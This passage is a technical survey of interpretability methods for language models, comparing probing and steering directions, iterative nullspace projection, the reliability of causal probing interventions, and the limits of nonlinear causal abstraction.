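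Logistic regression may have had less effect partly because the vectors added to the activations were shorter. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. Under this rule, a direction whose cosine with the difference of means is 0.5 is scaled to half the length of that difference, so adding it moves the activations only a quarter as far along the difference of means.

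The last two rows show another limit of steering. It can show that a direction affects the output, but not that the direction represents the property it is named after. The difference of means for likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model, although it was a poor classifier of truth on many datasets. On Spanish words, true statements are also the probable ones, so pushing towards "probable" may be enough to make the model answer "TRUE". *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports ten cases where steering worked even though the usual method couldn't read the answer.

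### Better for reading or better for steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of linear probes and controlled for the size of the push. Their directions are

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_w + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-),$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the within-class covariance. This is LDA with shrinkage, written with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$, so it runs from the difference of means, when $\lambda$ is very large, towards LDA as $\lambda$ approaches zero. With fewer examples than dimensions, as here, $\Sigma_w$ has no inverse, so the lower end of the range isn't true LDA. The researchers give $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per component, which makes $\alpha = \lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$. At $\lambda = \tau$ the estimated covariance and the identity matrix count equally, and at $\lambda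 = 10\tau$ the identity already has 91% of the weight.

To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker pushed along each one until it caused the same side effect, rather than pushing the same distance along each. They measured the side effect as the average KL divergence that the push caused in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. The steering effect was the change in the margin between the true answer and the best false one for truthfulness, and the change in the log-odds of positive words against negative ones for sentiment. The table gives the values of $\lambda$ whose results were within one standard error of the best. Its last column gives the steering effect at $\lambda=\tau$ as a share of the effect of the difference of means.

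| Property and model | Best AUROC | Best $\lambda$ for probing | Best $\lambda$ for steering | Steering at $\lambda=\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.960 | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.961 | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma-3-12B | 0.968 | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.981 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.76 |
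| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.966 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.79 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-3-12B | 0.978 | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 1.00 |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. But the difference of means was a much weaker probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89.

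The earlier two-component example, $h = (t+f,\ f)$, helps explain why. LDA's direction, $(1,-1)$, cancels the unrelated feature $f$ and reads only truth, $t$. Adding $(1,-1)$ to the activations gives $(t+f+1,\ f-1)$, which is what the network would have produced if $t$ were 2 higher and $f$ were 1 lower. The $-1$ that cancels $f$ in the probe's output also lowers $f$ when added to the activations. Adding the difference of means, $(2,0)$, also raises $t$ by 2 but doesn't change $f$.

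Sadeghi and Becker tested a similar idea by assuming that only the part of a push along the difference of means affects the behaviour. At the same side effect, the steering effect relative to the difference of means should then be

$$\frac{a_\lambda}{a_\infty}\,\cos(w_\lambda,\ \mu^+-\mu^-),$$

where $a_\lambda$ is the strength at which $w_\lambda$ reaches the allowed side effect and $a_\infty$ is the strength for the difference of means. For truthfulness in Qwen at $\lambda=\tau$, the prediction was 0.33 and the measured value 0.25. In Gemma the prediction was also 0.33, but the measured value was 0.64. The formula correctly predicts where along the range steering works best, but not always how well it works.

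The results for sentiment are less stable. An intermediate direction chosen on one half of the test data was tested on the other half, where it steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. But the probes used longer extracts from the reviews than the steering prompts did. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The best direction for probing still differed from the best direction for steering in all six cases.

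For a third property, the two roles were harder to separate. The researchers steered the models towards saying "I don't know" and counted how often this replaced wrong answers the models had given inconsistently. In LLaMA, steering along the difference of means raised this rate by 44 percentage points, and steering along the best probe's direction raised it by 32. In Qwen the figures were 30 and 28, and in Gemma both were 18. A random direction with the same side effect raised the rate by 7, 9 and 1 points in the three models respectively, so most of the effect was specific to the chosen directions.

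These experiments used directions calculated from means and covariances, not trained logistic regression or MLP probes. Still, they show that two linear probes can have a low cosine similarity without either having found the wrong property. Even for the same feature, LDA may be better for monitoring and the difference of means for steering.

### Removing one direction leaves others

*Refit the Probe* shows that a network may use a property even if removing the probe's direction leaves the network's accuracy unchanged. Suppose the activations store a property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first component. Removing that component gives $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but the activations still contain $y$, and a new probe fitted to them can read it from the second component. The network's accuracy drops sharply if it reads the first component and stays the same if it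 reads the second.

The study tested this on small networks that tracked whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even (parity), the combined effect of a series of permutations, or how deeply brackets were nested. After one direction was removed, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. For brackets, removing one direction lowered one network's accuracy by almost a third, though a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. For parity and permutations, it lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which could have suggested that the networks did not use the property.

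In a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, the researcher fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. For parity and permutations, removing all the directions found this way eliminated 78% to 98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network design. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. These results reversed the conclusion from the single-direction test.

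Even so, the erasure was often incomplete. The study stopped after removing 100 of the 128 possible directions, and in most cases a new probe still beat chance. On brackets, removing 100 random directions was itself very damaging, so the comparison is fairer after 32. At that point, removing the probe's directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 56% to 83%, compared with 1% to 28% for random ones. Removing dozens of probe directions may also delete other features correlated with the property, and the comparison with random directions doesn't control for this.

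One parity run gave the opposite result. After 23 removals, a new linear probe performed at chance, but the network still solved the task. The network may have encoded the information nonlinearly at that layer or used activations that the experiment did not change.

Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, found that information can remain in a nonlinear form after linear erasure. They trained probes to detect whether a prompt told Llama-3-8B to adopt one of six personas, such as using emoji or refusing to answer, and then removed 18 to 23 directions for each persona. New linear probes were 49% to 55% accurate, close to guessing. MLP probes reached 63% to 77%, and another nonlinear classifier, based on distances between activation vectors, reached 73% to 79%. Whether a persona counts as encoded after linear erasure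 still depends on the probe family.

The extra information found by nonlinear probes does not necessarily affect the model's behavior. Malik and ElSherief also used MLP probes to find directions for each persona, then strengthened or weakened the activations along them. This mostly had effects similar to using directions from linear probes. The main exception was a persona that answered in Chinese, which the MLP probes' directions strengthened about 50% more than the linear probes' directions did.

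### Linear and nonlinear interventions by layer

An intervention may leave the output unchanged because it failed to change the property. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured directly whether interventions changed the property. They tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy". They tried to change the subject's number without changing the number of the nearby noun, "keys".

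They trained separate probes, which they call validation probes, to check the result. Completeness measures how closely the validation probe's prediction for the target property matches the goal. When the goal is to turn a singular subject into a plural one, it is the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural". A second score measures how little the prediction for the other noun changes. The paper calls this selectivity, but it has nothing to do with the selectivity of control tasks. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

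$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

An intervention that does nothing leaves the other noun unaffected, but its completeness is low, so its reliability is low too. The table compares three of the six methods at BERT's last layer.

| Intervention | Completeness | Other noun unchanged | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, sets the opposite number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear, sets the opposite number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
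| Linear, removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The linear method that sets a new value uses the same classifiers as the method that removes number, but it moves the activations across each classifier's boundary. The nonlinear method follows the gradient of an MLP probe.

In layers 1 to 9, all three nonlinear methods were more reliable than the linear ones, but in layers 10 to 12 the linear method that sets a new value was best. Canby and colleagues suggest that the network may encode number more nonlinearly in early and middle layers, but they don't treat the result as proof. The methods also differ in how they move the activations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearity. A researcher who tests only linear interventions in an early layer could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use a property.

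The low scores for removal may partly reflect how the study measured it. A perfect removal should make the validation probe give singular and plural equal probability. But that probe was trained only on unaltered activations, where every subject is singular or plural, so its behaviour is hard to predict once that information is removed. *Refit the Probe* avoids this problem by training a new probe after each removal. Canby and colleagues did find that linear and MLP validation probes ranked the methods in the same order.

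### When the intervention can fit anything

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show that the test becomes meaningless if it allows nonlinear interventions without restriction. Researchers might want to allow them because some properties may have a nonlinear code.

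One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the person giving the mango was named first or second, and it answers with the other name. To look for this variable in a network, the researcher follows these steps:

1. Apply an invertible function $\phi$ to the activations, which gives new coordinates, and choose some of the coordinates to stand for the variable.
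2. Replace those coordinates with their values from another sentence.
3. Apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations, and run the rest of the network.
4. Check whether the output is the one the algorithm would give if its variable had the other sentence's value.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct outputs. The researcher trains $\phi$ to maximize this accuracy, so $\phi$ has much the same role as a probe. When $\phi$ is linear, the intervention swaps values along the directions that $\phi$ defines.

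Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough for its layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
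- The network gives the correct answers on the task.

Because the activations identify the input, $\phi$ can in effect determine which sentence each set of coordinates came from. Swapping coordinates creates combinations that no real sentence produces, and $\phi^{-1}$ can map these to activations that yield the desired output. The match then reflects what $\phi$ has learned about the later layers, not a variable that the network computes.

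Unlike the theorem, the experiments covered networks that could not do the task. A nonlinear $\phi$ reached 100% accuracy on the task with names even in randomly initialised Pythia language models. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer $\phi$ was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear $\phi$ was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

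That pattern makes the linear version look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal justification for preferring it. Even the linear $\phi$ was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too. Researchers who test by intervention therefore still have to choose a probe family when they decide which functions to allow for $\phi$.

Testing on new data partly helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the accuracy of the learned $\phi$ fell sharply. A study that relies on a nonlinear intervention should therefore test it on names, words or topics that were not in its training data, and repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network.
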